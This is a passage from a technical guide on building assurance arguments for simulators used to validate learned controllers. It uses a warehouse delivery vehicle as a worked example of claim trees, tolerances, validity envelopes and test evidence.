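Engineers usually build a simulator from submodels, and the argument can be divided the same way. The delivery vehicle's simulator has submodels of the sensors, the vehicle and its surroundings. Dividing the argument lets specialists argue for the parts they know. It can also reveal missing parts. For example, Imrie and colleagues' simulator includes no people or other vehicles, but a realistic warehouse would contain agents, such as people and forklifts, that move and react to the vehicle.

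Keane and colleagues divide their argument by the stages that data pass through in the simulator. Radar records and other data go through a pipeline into a virtual airspace, a predictor calculates where each aircraft will fly, and AI agents act on the results. They make 11 main property claims across these four stages, and present the tree of claims as a map of the evidence they still need, not as a finished case.

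The team checks each stage against a different reference. It compares the virtual airspace with the processed records, then compares the predictor with a replay of real flights inside the virtual airspace. This makes errors easier to locate, but each comparison relies on the one before it. For example, the virtual airspace advances in six-second steps. The predictor and the replay both use these steps, so comparing them cannot reveal any error the steps introduce. The team has to measure that error separately by comparing the replay with the radar data.

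A deeper problem is that credible components need not make a credible simulator. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, point out that acceptable errors in the submodels may accumulate to an unacceptable error in the whole. Suppose that the delivery vehicle takes 40 centimetres to stop in the simulator, and that three things differ in reality:

- The real vehicle takes 10% further to stop, which adds 4 centimetres.
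- The real sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 3 centimetres, so the vehicle brakes late.
- The real braking command takes effect 50 milliseconds later, during which a vehicle moving at one metre per second travels 5 centimetres.

Each error might be within its own submodel's tolerance, but together they add up to 12 centimetres. A vehicle that stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle in the simulator would therefore hit it in reality.

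For small errors, engineers can estimate the combined effect with a sum:

$$\Delta y\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y$ is an output, such as the distance left between the vehicle and an obstacle, $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in quantity $x_i$, and the derivative is how strongly $y$ responds to that quantity. The formula assumes that this response is roughly linear. Collisions break this assumption, because the same small error may make no difference in 99 missions and cause a crash in the hundredth.

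More elaborate methods explore the whole range of each parameter, but Barbedienne and colleagues find that they still measure the influence of single parameters, such as a friction coefficient, while the team needs to know how much a whole submodel matters. If the submodel leaves out an effect, it has no parameter for that effect to vary.

To see what a submodel contributes, Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing it with a simpler or degraded version. Researchers often remove parts of a neural network for this purpose, but removing the wheels from a vehicle simulator would leave the other submodels without inputs. If a much cruder sensor model barely changed the collision rate, the team could spend its effort elsewhere. The swap would show how much the sensor model matters in these missions, but not whether it is accurate. Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed seven families of methods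 and concluded that none adequately settles whether an assembly of submodels is credible.

### Splitting by product of the modelling work

Building a simulator also produces research questions, requirements, lists of assumptions and plans for experiments, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the results. *Potential and Challenges of Assurance Cases for Simulation Validation* (Wilsdorf, Zschaler and colleagues, 2024) therefore offers 13 argument patterns that cover all these products. It illustrates them with an earlier simulation of how cells take in LRP6, a signalling receptor. Cells can do this by two routes, and theories conflict about when they use each one.

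| Product | Claims, by pattern number | In the cell study |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1: It is relevant. 2: Simulation can answer it. | New data contradict existing theories, and earlier simulations have answered related questions. |
| Required behaviour | 3: Each requirement is relevant to the question. 4: Someone can assess it. 5: The set of requirements is suitable. | The model must match measurements of LRP6 on the cell surface over time. Three independent publications report the same behaviour. |
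| Other requirements | 6: Each one reflects the project's needs. | The modeller had to use a particular modelling language, which was already familiar and could represent randomness and compartments. |
| Inputs and outputs | 7: They fit the problem. 8: The inputs are reliable. | The inputs are the speeds of the two routes, with ranges from published measurements. |
| Assumptions and simplifications | 9: Each one is sensible for this question. | About 30% of the receptors sit in one kind of membrane region. The model leaves out a second receptor because cells have plenty of it. |
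| Simulation model | 10: The software implements the design. 11: The model is valid. | The model reproduces the required measurements, and also data from an experiment that played no part in building it. |
| Simulation experiments | 12: The design is suitable. 13: The team ran them correctly. | The team tried all combinations of the two speeds and repeated the runs often enough for 95% confidence. |

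The independent data in the row on the simulation model matter because the team had searched through many configurations for one that matched the required measurements. The match alone is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict anything new.

Wilsdorf and colleagues skip pattern 5 because the cell study has only one behavioural requirement. This seems to be a mistake, because a team with only one requirement has more reason to ask whether it is enough. If the only requirement on the delivery vehicle's simulator were that stopping distances match, a simulator with badly wrong steering could meet it.

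The patterns are good at exposing decisions that nobody has defended, such as leaving something out of the model. They fit learned controllers less well. In a scientific study, researchers choose the inputs for each experiment and can defend their choice under pattern 12, but during training the policy chooses its own actions and may reach states that nobody planned to simulate.

Wilsdorf and colleagues also admit that a hierarchy handles links between products poorly. The reason for an assumption may lie in the research question, which is on another branch, and the diagram typically records that link only as a remark in the text. The diagram shows only the final products, so a reader cannot tell how or why the simulator changed during the study.

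### Splitting by interface with the real system

Another way to divide the argument is to look at everything that passes between the controller and its world. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn to defend computer networks. Its guidance draws on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists.

The reality gap can be divided into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and a real one. The *modelling gap* arises when developers turn the problem into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning agent needs. An agent trained on a real network with real attackers would face no virtualisation gap, but its developers could still give it the wrong observations.

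Participants in the workshop repeatedly raised the problem of "magic" observations, which are available in a simulator but not in real life. A simulator can give the agent an exact list of the computers an attacker has taken over, while a real defender has to work this out from logs and alerts. The delivery vehicle may have the same problem. Of its 48 inputs, 32 come from rings of range sensors that detect the goal and the unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues describe these as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a laser cannot detect radiation, magnetism or the fact that a patch of floor is the destination. A real vehicle would need a map or beacons to supply this information, and these would introduce errors and delays. Someone who argued component by component might miss this, because a simulated sensor that returns the exact distance to the goal looks accurate.

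The other parts of the interface raise similar questions:

- *Actions* should correspond to things that the real system can do. Their effects should also show up in later observations wherever they would in practice.
- *Time steps* have to represent events that overlap and vary in length. Many network simulators make attackers, users and defenders take turns, although real ones act at the same time.
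- *Rewards* have no counterpart in the real system, so the claim has to be that earning them serves the real goal. A reward that values an ordinary user's computer as highly as an essential server would teach the wrong priorities.

A correct interface is weak evidence that the model behind it is accurate. The failures *AI Sandboxes* lists include connecting a real controller to an unvalidated physical model and mistaking evidence about the interface for evidence that results will transfer. The delivery vehicle's simulator could send readings in the right format, at the right times and with realistic noise, but compute them for a vehicle with far too much grip.

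### From a property to a set of requirements

All these ways of splitting produce claims such as "the simulated vehicle moves like the real one", which is narrower than the top claim but still vague. The property pattern from Bloomfield and colleagues, which replaces a property P with a set of requirements R, is useful here. Its side claim, that R captures P, depends on three qualities:

- *Well-defined* requirements meet the usual quality criteria, such as being unambiguous, consistent, feasible and possible to verify.
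- *Complete* requirements address every applicable safety issue, at every stage of the system's life.
- *Valid* requirements cover the behaviour needed to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

These qualities overlap, but a set of requirements can have one and lack another. Suppose P is "the simulated vehicle moves enough like the real one to predict collisions" and R requires the simulated stopping distance and turning rate to be within 10% of the real values. R is not well-defined until it specifies when the measurement of stopping distance starts. It is incomplete if it leaves out cargo weight. It is invalid if the 10% limit applies to the average error but collisions come from the occasional stop that is much longer than predicted. The team could have excellent evidence that the simulator meets every requirement in R even though it predicts collisions poorly.

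Bloomfield and colleagues also want each requirement to be traceable down to the design and test cases and up to a stated need. Tracing the 10% figure upwards means deriving it from the limit on collisions.

### A worked tree for the delivery vehicle

The tree below splits the claim about collisions mainly by component, because different specialists would test the wheels, the sensors and the warehouse layout. Its claims about timing, software and repeatability come from the split by property, and G7 comes from the split by interface. The version numbers and tolerances are invented. Every claim without subclaims still needs evidence.

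```
G1 (goal): In missions of up to 250 steps, at up to 1 m/s on dry, level
           concrete, the real collision probability of controller
           release 3 is at most 2 percentage points above its
           probability in simulator version 1.4.
  S1 (strategy): Argument over components, timing and software
    G2: The simulated vehicle moves like the real one.
      G3: Real stopping distance is at most 10% longer than simulated.
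      G4: Real turning rate is at most 10% lower than simulated.
      G5: Real wheels slip no more than simulated wheels when the
          vehicle speeds up.
    G6: The simulated sensors are like the real ones.
      G7: The real vehicle can obtain all 48 inputs.
      G8: Real sensors overstate the distance to the obstacle by at
          most 3 cm more than simulated sensors do.
    G9: The simulated surroundings are like the warehouse.
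      G10: Real missions start close to an obstacle no more often
           than simulated missions do.
      G11: The vehicle's area contains nothing else that it could hit.
    G12: Real commands take effect at most 50 ms later than simulated.
    G13: The software computes what its specification describes.
    G14: Repeating a mission with the same random seed gives the
         same result.
```

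Most of the claims are one-sided, like G1. If the real vehicle stops sooner than the simulated one, the simulator is wrong, but collisions are usually less likely in reality than in simulation.

G11 is the most doubtful claim in the tree because it holds for a fenced area with one fixed obstacle but not for almost any working warehouse. If people can walk into the area, the team has to add them to the simulator and argue that they move realistically, which is much harder than measuring a stopping distance.

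### Do the subclaims add up?

The subclaims needed to establish a parent claim often include some that are easy to forget. *PLACIDUS* (2024), a method for building families of related assurance cases, gives the example of a claim based on model checking, in which software searches a mathematical model of a system for violations of a property. The claim needs four subclaims: the model represents the system, the specification expresses the property correctly, the search found no violations, and the search procedure is sound. The third is the result of the check, and it would mean little without the other three.

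A reviewer can test a split by trying to describe a situation in which every subclaim is true but the parent claim is false. This is easy for G1. The tolerances in G3, G8 and G12 added up to 12 centimetres in the earlier example, so the real vehicle could hit obstacles that the simulated one avoids even though all three claims are true. The underlying problem is that the subclaims are in percentages, centimetres and milliseconds, while G1 is about a probability, and nothing in the tree connects the two.

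The team could make the connection by adding a claim that the collision probability rises by at most two percentage points when the simulator contains all the permitted errors at once. The tree has four numerical tolerances. Setting each error to either zero or its limit gives 16 combinations, and the team could run a few thousand simulated missions for each. If one combination raised the collision probability by five points, the tolerances would have to be tighter. This experiment takes little compute, but it covers only the errors the team has thought of.

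The tree also leaves out factors such as cargo. A heavy load lengthens the stop of a vehicle that brakes with its motors, so if the team tested G3 with an empty vehicle, G3 might hold for the test drives but not for most deliveries.

Imrie and colleagues' results suggest that G10 is an important claim. Their controller collided in 7.6% of the missions that started near the obstacle, compared with 5.4% of random missions. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the whole tolerance in G1, although with so few missions it could be due to chance. Getting the starting positions wrong might therefore use up the tolerance even if the simulator's physics were accurate.

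The controller's own reactions are harder to deal with, because each reaction to the sensor readings changes the next readings. A longer delay can then turn a smooth correction into a series of swerves. Whether it does depends on the controller as much as on the simulator, so claims about separate components cannot rule out the swerving. The team needs at least one claim about the complete vehicle, supported by real missions.

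A team could estimate a collision rate near 5% to within roughly two percentage points by running about 500 real missions, with a foam obstacle to prevent damage. It would then hardly need the simulator to judge release 3, but the measured rate would apply only to that release. The property claims become valuable when release 4 arrives and the team wants to avoid running another 500 missions. G3, G4 and G5 describe the vehicle, so their evidence still applies if the new controller stays within the speeds and manoeuvres that the team tested.

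## Assumptions, justifications and the conditions in which the claims hold

Everything the claims depend on, including the limits on a new controller's speeds and manoeuvres, has to be written down where a later reader will notice it.

### One fact, four ways to record it

An author can include the friction of the warehouse floor in the argument as context, an assumption, a justification or a claim with evidence, and reviewers have a different task in each case.

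| Element | Example | What a reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "Friction" means the coefficient between the vehicle's tyres and the floor. | Check that the argument uses the term this way throughout. |
| Assumption | Friction is the same everywhere in the warehouse. | Decide whether to accept this without evidence. |
| Justification | The simulator uses one friction value because the warehouse has one type of floor. | Decide whether this is a good reason. |
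| Supported claim | Friction across the warehouse is within 10% of the simulator's value. | Examine the measurements. |

Suppose the author instead writes "Friction is constant" in a context box attached to the top claim. The statement now applies to the whole argument, but it looks like a definition, so nothing prompts reviewers to ask whether it is true. Nobody measures the floor, and the team learns about the polished strip beside the loading bay when a vehicle slides along it. SCSC gives a similar example, in which a claim about a system's failure rate has the context "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single fault disables several parts at once. SCSC recommends recording this as an assumption.

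Even that may be too generous, because a system that relies on backups may owe most of its low failure rate to the absence of such faults. If the top claim would fail without an assumption that could be checked with reasonable effort, the assumption should instead be a claim supported by evidence. The assumption about friction meets both conditions, and surveying a warehouse floor to check it might take an afternoon.

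Authors also put evidence in context boxes. If the log of test drives were context for the claim about stopping distance, the claim would have nothing below it, and reviewers might never ask whether the log was sufficient. Justifications can hide factual claims too. In the GSN fragment for the wheels, the justification for the 10% threshold was that the variation in training covers an error of that size. This is a prediction, which the team could test by running the trained controller with a 10% error in the simulated wheels.

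### Assumptions about the world and simplifications in the model

"Friction is constant" is also ambiguous, because it could be a belief about the warehouse or a decision about the simulator. Wilsdorf and colleagues, whose argument patterns cover all the products of a simulation study, distinguish the two. Modellers make an *assumption* when they are uncertain about the real world, and a *simplification* when they choose to model something less elaborately than they could. An assumption may well be true, but a simplification is usually false, like the simulated battery that drains by one unit per step. The modeller has to argue that the inaccuracy doesn't matter for the intended use.

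The pattern offers the same three kinds of support for both:

- *People.* The team can identify assumptions and simplifications together with experts in the subject and in the modelling method, and keep the interview notes as evidence. Warehouse staff know where the floor gets wet, but probably not how much grip the vehicle loses there.
- *Process.* The team can run separate experiments to estimate the effect on the results. In a sensitivity analysis, for example, it might rerun the vehicle's missions with friction 10%, 20% and 30% lower.
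- *Prior knowledge.* Earlier studies may have validated the same assumption or simplification, or specialists may commonly accept it. A published friction value for rubber on concrete helps only if the tyres and the floor are similar.

Sensitivity experiments can reduce how much the team has to assume. If the collision rate hardly changes until friction falls by 30%, the team no longer has to assume that friction is constant, only that it is at most 30% below the simulator's value, which is easier to defend. The experiment cannot show that the real floor meets this condition, so someone still has to measure its friction. Where a simplification leaves something out, the team has to build the more detailed version at least once to see what difference it makes.

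A justification can also support something other than the assumption it is given for. Wilsdorf and colleagues defend the cell study's assumption that about 30% of the receptors sit in one kind of membrane region by arguing that the receptors' exact positions matter little to the research question. That is a good reason to simplify the model by leaving the positions out, but it does little to support the figure of 30%. Running the model with 20% and 40% would show whether the figure affects the results.

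### The validity envelope

A simulator's validity envelope is the range of conditions, controllers and durations for which its developers claim its results hold. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) warns that the boundaries of a model's validity are sometimes poorly documented or understood, so users lack a clear guide to where they can apply it.

The conditions include both variables in the simulator, such as speed and load, and things the simulator leaves out. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) uses the term "influencing factors" for properties of the environment that are outside a model's control but can affect its range of validity. Temperature might be one for the delivery vehicle, because the simulator has no temperature setting and tyres that the team tested at 20°C may grip differently in a cold store.

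Listing a separate limit for each condition can overstate the range in which a claim holds. If the team tested an empty vehicle at full speed and a loaded one at half speed, it has evidence for the highest speed and the heaviest load, but not for the two together, when the stopping distance is likely to be longest.

Controllers need limits because their commands determine which parts of the simulated physics are used. The robotic fish's developers capped the frequency of its tail. The delivery vehicle's team could similarly limit how fast each wheel command may change, and then claim that the simulator is accurate for any controller that obeys the limit. That claim is much easier to check than one about "similar controllers".

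Duration matters because small errors accumulate. A simulated vehicle that runs 1% too fast is 10 centimetres ahead of the real one after 10 metres. Learned simulators can exceed an error limit within seconds. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) allowed an average position error of half a lane's width, and two driving simulators stayed within it for only 1.6 and 3.2 seconds. Training and testing may also need different durations. The delivery vehicle's training missions can run twice as long as its real ones, so a claim about training has to cover the longer duration.

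### Writing the envelope into claims

The top claim about the delivery vehicle's simulator already includes part of its envelope, namely the limits on mission length, speed, floor and controller release. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more formal version for automated driving. Each part of the simulator has a contract, with an assumption $A$ about operating conditions and a guarantee $G$ about accuracy under those conditions. Unlike a GSN assumption, a contract assumption is a condition that the user must meet.

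Each test case has a contract too, covering the conditions that will arise and the accuracy that the verdict needs. The simulator is suitable for the test if

$$A_{\text{test}}\subseteq A_{\text{sim}}\quad\text{and}\quad G_{\text{sim}}\subseteq G_{\text{test}}$$

A simulator's guarantee must cover every condition in the test and be at least as strict as the test requires. Suppose that simulated stopping distances are guaranteed to be within 10% of real ones for loads up to 20 kilograms. The simulator can then be used for a test with a 15-kilogram load that tolerates an error of 12%, but not for one with a 25-kilogram load.

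A mission can start inside the envelope and leave it later, for instance when the controller swerves harder than anyone did in the test drives. Braun and colleagues therefore propose generating monitors from the contracts. A monitor checks the recorded variables against the limits and reports which variable broke a limit and at which time step. It cannot check anything that the simulator doesn't represent, such as temperature. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that contracts for automated driving are necessarily incomplete, and they have not yet shown that the approach works with production simulators.

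When a mission leaves the envelope, its result is no longer evidence about the real vehicle, though a collision is still worth investigating. The team cannot simply delete the mission, because controllers may be most likely to leave the envelope when they are performing badly. Imrie and colleagues' controller collided in 27 of 500 random missions. If another 20 missions had left the envelope, deleting them would give a collision rate of 27 in 480, or 5.6%. Counting them as collisions would give 47 in 500, or 9.4%, just under the 10% limit and with almost no room for chance or simulator error. The team should use the higher figure unless it can extend the envelope or repeat those missions with the real vehicle.

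### Separating the test result from the conclusion about deployment

Even a mission that stays inside the envelope is only an observation about a simulated vehicle. *AI Sandboxes* proposes separating each claim into an observation and a conclusion about deployment. The observation describes a property that the system had in the test environment over the scenarios the team ran, along with the assumptions, interventions, measurement method and uncertainty. It supports the conclusion about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it.

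With Imrie and colleagues' result standing in for controller release 3, the claim about collisions might read:

> In simulator version 1.4, controller release 3 collided in 27 of 500 missions with randomly placed objects. The simulator logged all contacts and ended each mission at the first collision. At 95% confidence, the collision probability in such missions is at most about 7.4%. These results support the claim that release 3 collides in at most 10% of warehouse missions, but only to the extent that the six assumptions below hold.

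| Assumption about | What the team has to state for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The simulated wheels, sensors and delays are within their tolerances. |
| Coverage | Real missions contain nothing important that the 500 missions lacked, such as people or ramps. |
| Observability | The log includes glancing contacts as well as head-on ones. |
| Containment | The tests cannot hurt anyone. This is trivial in pure simulation but not in test drives. |
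| Transfer | The real collision probability is at most 2 percentage points above the simulated one. |
| Governance | Whoever approves the release can see all 500 missions, including the failures. |

The transfer assumption is the top claim of the simulator's argument, so "assumption" has a broader meaning here than in GSN. Several of these statements need evidence before anyone relies on them. The governance row has no counterpart in the tree of property claims, even though results from a perfectly accurate simulator could be misleading if someone removed the failed missions from the report.

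The paper applies the form to CARLA, a driving simulator. A high success rate in CARLA shows only that the driving software handled the modelled scenarios. To claim that the software is safe for city streets, a developer would also need to measure its timing on the car's own hardware and compare the results with real driving. The paper's rule is that a conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so running more simulated missions without these checks would not strengthen the claim about city streets.

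### Working back from the requirement to a tolerance

The transfer assumption allows a gap of 2 percentage points. The team can justify this figure by starting from the safety requirement. The limit on collisions is 10%, and the 500 missions show with 95% confidence that the simulated collision probability is at most about 7.4%. The error $\varepsilon$ by which the simulator may understate the real probability is then

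$$\varepsilon\le 0.10-0.074=0.026$$

A tolerance of 2 percentage points fits, with a little to spare. Running more missions would allow a larger tolerance, because it would reduce the uncertainty due to chance. With the same collision rate over 5,000 missions, the upper limit would fall to about 6% and the simulator could be wrong by 4 points. A controller that collided in 8% of 500 missions would leave no room for simulator error, so the tolerance depends on the controller as well as the requirement.

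The next step is to convert percentage points into physical quantities. The team can lengthen the simulated stopping distance a little at a time, rerun the missions, and note when the collision probability has risen by the share of the 2 points that it allows for stopping errors. A tolerance of 10% is justified if this happens when the stopping distance is 12% longer, but too loose if it happens at 6%.

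*Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to autonomous ships. One system on the ship estimates where other vessels are, and another plans a route around them. To find out how accurate the estimates must be for the ship to avoid collisions, the team simulated encounters with one other vessel and added random errors to that vessel's estimated position. They ran 1,000 simulations at each level of error.

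When the vessels' paths crossed, the average closest distance between them fell from 358 metres without errors to about 330 metres once the errors' standard deviation reached 8 metres. When they met head-on, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, even with a standard deviation above 15 metres. Larger errors also made the ship change course more often, although the rules for preventing collisions at sea call for few, obvious manoeuvres.

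Turning these results into a requirement takes a minimum acceptable distance, which the study does not set. If the average distance had to be at least 340 metres, the crossing encounters would require a standard deviation below 8 metres, while the head-on encounters would still be acceptable at 15 metres. The requirement therefore has to be based on the most demanding situation. The average distance is also a weak measure of safety, because collisions come from unusually close passes and the distances varied more as the errors grew.

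The study covers two kinds of encounter in calm, open water, and its random errors are not based on measurements of real sensors. Any requirement derived from it would depend on how accurately the simulator models ships' responses. The reasoning would be similarly circular if the delivery vehicle's team used its simulator to decide how accurate the simulator has to be. The team can reduce this problem by repeating a few of the runs with the real vehicle, for instance by deliberately delaying its brakes in front of a foam obstacle.

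Some teams instead ask experts how much error to accept. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents exercises from a course for human trainees. Their simulator had to reproduce flights from the training college's simulators closely enough to preserve the planned conflicts between aircraft. Controllers on the course must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. On the instructors' advice, the team accepted errors of up to half of each distance. Fewer than 8% of aircraft exceeded these thresholds in any assessment, and the team checked those by hand.

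An error threshold of half the required separation cannot alone guarantee that the conflicts stay the same, because two aircraft that are each 2.5 miles out of place, in opposite directions, could lose all 5 miles between them. In practice the average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less, which is much more reassuring than the threshold.

A tolerance also needs a confidence level. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example in which a vehicle has near-misses in 17 of 500 real runs (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated runs (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, but the simulator fails a tolerance of 2 points at 95% confidence because, with so few runs, the true difference could plausibly exceed 2 points. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

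### Checking assumptions in operation

Some assumptions are about things that will change after the vehicle enters service. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier work that uses monitors to detect when a running system departs from its designers' assumptions. For the delivery vehicle, a gate sensor could check that nobody has entered the area, and comparing wheel speed with actual movement could reveal a slippery floor.

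The team can decide what to monitor by looking for ways each claim might be false. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy that links each of these possible flaws, called challenges, to the claim it threatens, to evidence that operators can collect, and to a trigger. For example, one claim in the vehicle's tree is that real missions start close to an obstacle no more often than simulated ones do. The challenge is that staff may leave pallets near the starting point, and the trigger could be a week in which close starts are more common than in the simulator.

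A check can also be inconclusive. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends classifying conditions as established, violated or unknown, where "unknown" includes missing or outdated information. If the gate sensor has sent no data for ten minutes, the vehicle should not treat the gate as closed. The paper also separates detecting a broken assumption from preventing harm. A vehicle that checks for slipping once a second can travel a metre at full speed before it detects a slip, and it then needs at least another 40 centimetres to stop. The argument needs evidence that this distance is available, or the vehicle has to check more often. Stopping may also be the wrong response, since a stationary vehicle could block a fire exit.

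Most monitors report only whether a limit has been broken. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that they typically don't update the estimated probability of failure, and that the conditions may be uncertain. For example, a damp floor might count as either wet or dry. A monitor can therefore show that an assumption is in doubt without showing how much of the safety margin is left.

### Changes that reopen the argument

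The team can plan for many changes by recording in advance which claims each one affects:

| Change | What the team has to revisit |
|---|---|
| New simulator version | All comparisons with the real vehicle that used the old version |
| New controller release | The collision claim, the tolerances, and whether the controller stays inside the envelope |
| New tyres, motors or sensors | The claims about stopping, turning, slipping and sensor errors |
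| New warehouse layout or floor | The claims about friction, starting positions and what the vehicle could hit |
| Stricter limit on collisions | The 2-point tolerance and everything the team derived from it |

A new simulator version can change results even if the vehicle model stays the same. *AI Sandboxes* lists physics engines, solver settings and code for graphics processors among the possible causes. A simple first check is to replay stored missions with the same random seeds and compare the results. If they differ, the team has to find out whether the differences affect the evidence.

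When evidence falls short, SCSC advises weakening the claim it supports, then revising every higher claim that depends on it. Suppose the warehouse gets a new floor coating and real stopping distances are now up to 15% longer than simulated ones. The team can change the tolerance from 10% to 15%, but it then has to rerun the missions with the larger error. If the collision probability could now be 3 points higher than in the simulator, the difference exceeds the 2.6 points available, and the evidence no longer supports using release 3 on that floor. The team could correct the simulator's friction value and test again, or it could lower the vehicle's top speed and limit the argument to a smaller envelope.

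## Evidence for the property claims

The claims at the bottom of the delivery vehicle's tree concern software, timing, motion, sensors and the warehouse, and each needs a different test. Tests of the software and its timing should come first, because every comparison with the real vehicle depends on the simulator computing what its developers intended.

### Software, timing and repeatability

Software tests compare the simulator with its own specification, so they don't need a real vehicle. The most useful tests have a known answer. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 on a level floor, a vehicle braking from 1 metre per second at the limit of its grip should stop in 10.2 centimetres. If the simulator gives a different distance, the code is wrong, even if the real floor has a different friction coefficient. Developers can also halve the simulator's time step and rerun the same missions. If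 stopping distances change noticeably, the original step was too long.

Practical guidance from the University of York calls for confidence in how well the developers built the software, in the fidelity of the simulated sensor data, and in both positive and negative results. The guidance draws on TIGARS, a project that tested a self-driving golf cart. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the cart used a neural network to recognise people and vehicles, a stereo camera to judge distances, and lidar as a further check. The team tested the cart's speed control in a fully virtual simulator called ViViD, and then tested the real cart on rollers in a small room.

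ViViD was too slow to simulate the lidar in full detail, so the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead, which was enough for its test cases. Even on a powerful computer, ViViD processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and the lag accumulated. The lag matters for a cart that compares camera distances with lidar distances, because the two may describe different moments. The timing also varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. The team tried to tie the time stamps to the slowest input, but this did not fully solve the problem.

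Without repeatability, a team cannot trust its regression tests, which rerun old test cases after a change to check that nothing else has broken. If the cart brakes later than it did last week, the cause may be the new code or the simulator's timing. The delivery vehicle's team would have the same problem when comparing a new controller release with the old one.

The team can support the claim that the same random seed gives the same result by running a few hundred missions twice on every type of computer it uses and comparing the full logs. Comparing only the outcomes is not enough, because two runs can differ in many steps and still both reach the goal. Repeatability also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, since a simulator with too much grip can have the same excess grip in every run.

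The claim that real commands take effect at most 50 milliseconds later than simulated ones requires measurements on the real vehicle. The team has to time many commands while the vehicle's computer is as busy as it would be in a mission. An average difference of 30 milliseconds would not be enough to support the claim, because some commands could still exceed the 50-millisecond limit.

### Motion and sensor readings

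Teams usually support claims about motion with a recorded trajectory. They drive the real vehicle around a test area, log every wheel command and track the vehicle's position with cameras. They then start the simulated vehicle from the same position and give it the same commands.

The team can do the comparison in two ways. It can reset the simulated vehicle to its recorded position before every step, which isolates the error in each step, or it can let the simulation run on, so that errors build up as they would in a mission. At 1 metre per second and ten steps per second, a speed error of 1% is only 1 millimetre per step. The cameras might not detect that in one step, but the longer comparison would reveal it.

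The drives have to include hard braking, sharp turns and sudden acceleration with both light and heavy loads, because the claims cover all of these. Developers often adjust friction and other settings until the simulator matches some recordings, so they should test it on recordings they didn't use for the adjustment. If real stopping distances exceed simulated ones by less than 10% in each of 60 test drives, the team can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 95% of such stops. The claim in the tree covers every stop, and test drives alone can't establish that, however many there are.

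Replaying recorded commands also cannot capture feedback, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out. In a real mission, the controller's reaction to what it senses changes what it senses next. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from missions in which the controller itself drives.

To check the sensors, the team can place the vehicle at measured distances from an obstacle and compare the real readings with those the simulator computes for the same positions. It should vary the angle and the material, since glass and black rubber may return little of a sensor's light. The claim allows the real sensors to overstate the distance by up to 3 centimetres more than the simulated ones, so the largest errors matter more than the average.

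Tests with the golf cart revealed poor object detection, unwanted stops and missed obstacles, none of which had occurred in the simulator, ViViD. In the test room, the team placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart. The neural network often classified the whole panel as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the car, and it sometimes mistook other equipment for a fridge. Distance measurements varied so much at close range that a stationary object at a safe distance sometimes registered as too close. A single error of this kind would stop the cart, because after any brake command it had to halt completely before it could speed up again. The lidar, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, failed to detect some obstacles there.

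However, the test room had its own reality gap. Its cars were flat pictures on white panels, and the team had scaled down speeds and distances to fit the room, which put objects closer to the sensors than the cart's specification assumed. A failure in the room therefore does not show that the cart would fail on a road. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that many of their findings were unrelated to machine learning but undermined confidence in the test environment and equipment, which made even the expected results hard to trust.

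Errors in simulated sensor readings matter only if they affect what the controller does. Scores for visual realism are not enough to establish this, because two images can look alike to an engineer and still produce different responses in a neural network. The delivery vehicle's team can test for the effect by giving the controller real and simulated readings from the same position and comparing the resulting wheel commands.

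### Scenario sets and coverage

To claim that the simulator covers the operating environment, the team needs evidence that the simulator can represent the relevant conditions and that the simulated missions include them. The team can list the conditions and count the simulated missions in each combination. For example, two floor surfaces, three loads and four starting distances from the obstacle make 24 combinations. Warehouse records can then show how often each combination occurs in practice, which is the evidence needed to claim that real missions start close to an obstacle no more often than simulated ones do.

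Counting only covers conditions that somebody thought to list. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to look for others. One model writes a layout of obstacles and numbered tiles, and a second criticises it. A simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning then has to visit the tiles in order without hitting anything. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar layouts; otherwise, it writes different ones. The whole process runs on a laptop.

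The team compared this method with two kinds of random layout, using 512 layouts per method and 50 runs of each layout. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in this method's layouts than in the random ones. The worst layout packed obstacles around the starting point and led to 89 collisions in 50 runs. The delivery vehicle's controller had a similar weakness when the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

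The comparison somewhat favours the language models. The random layouts had 1 to 10 obstacles, or 5 to 10, while the generated ones usually had 10 and sometimes more, against the instructions. Some of the extra failures may come from the extra obstacles. Random layouts with 10 obstacles each would have been a fairer baseline.

The generated layouts also covered less of the floor, and their obstacles lay mostly in eight directions from the centre. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage, and they recommend using generated layouts alongside random ones. They use the results as evidence in a GSN argument about the robot's navigation.

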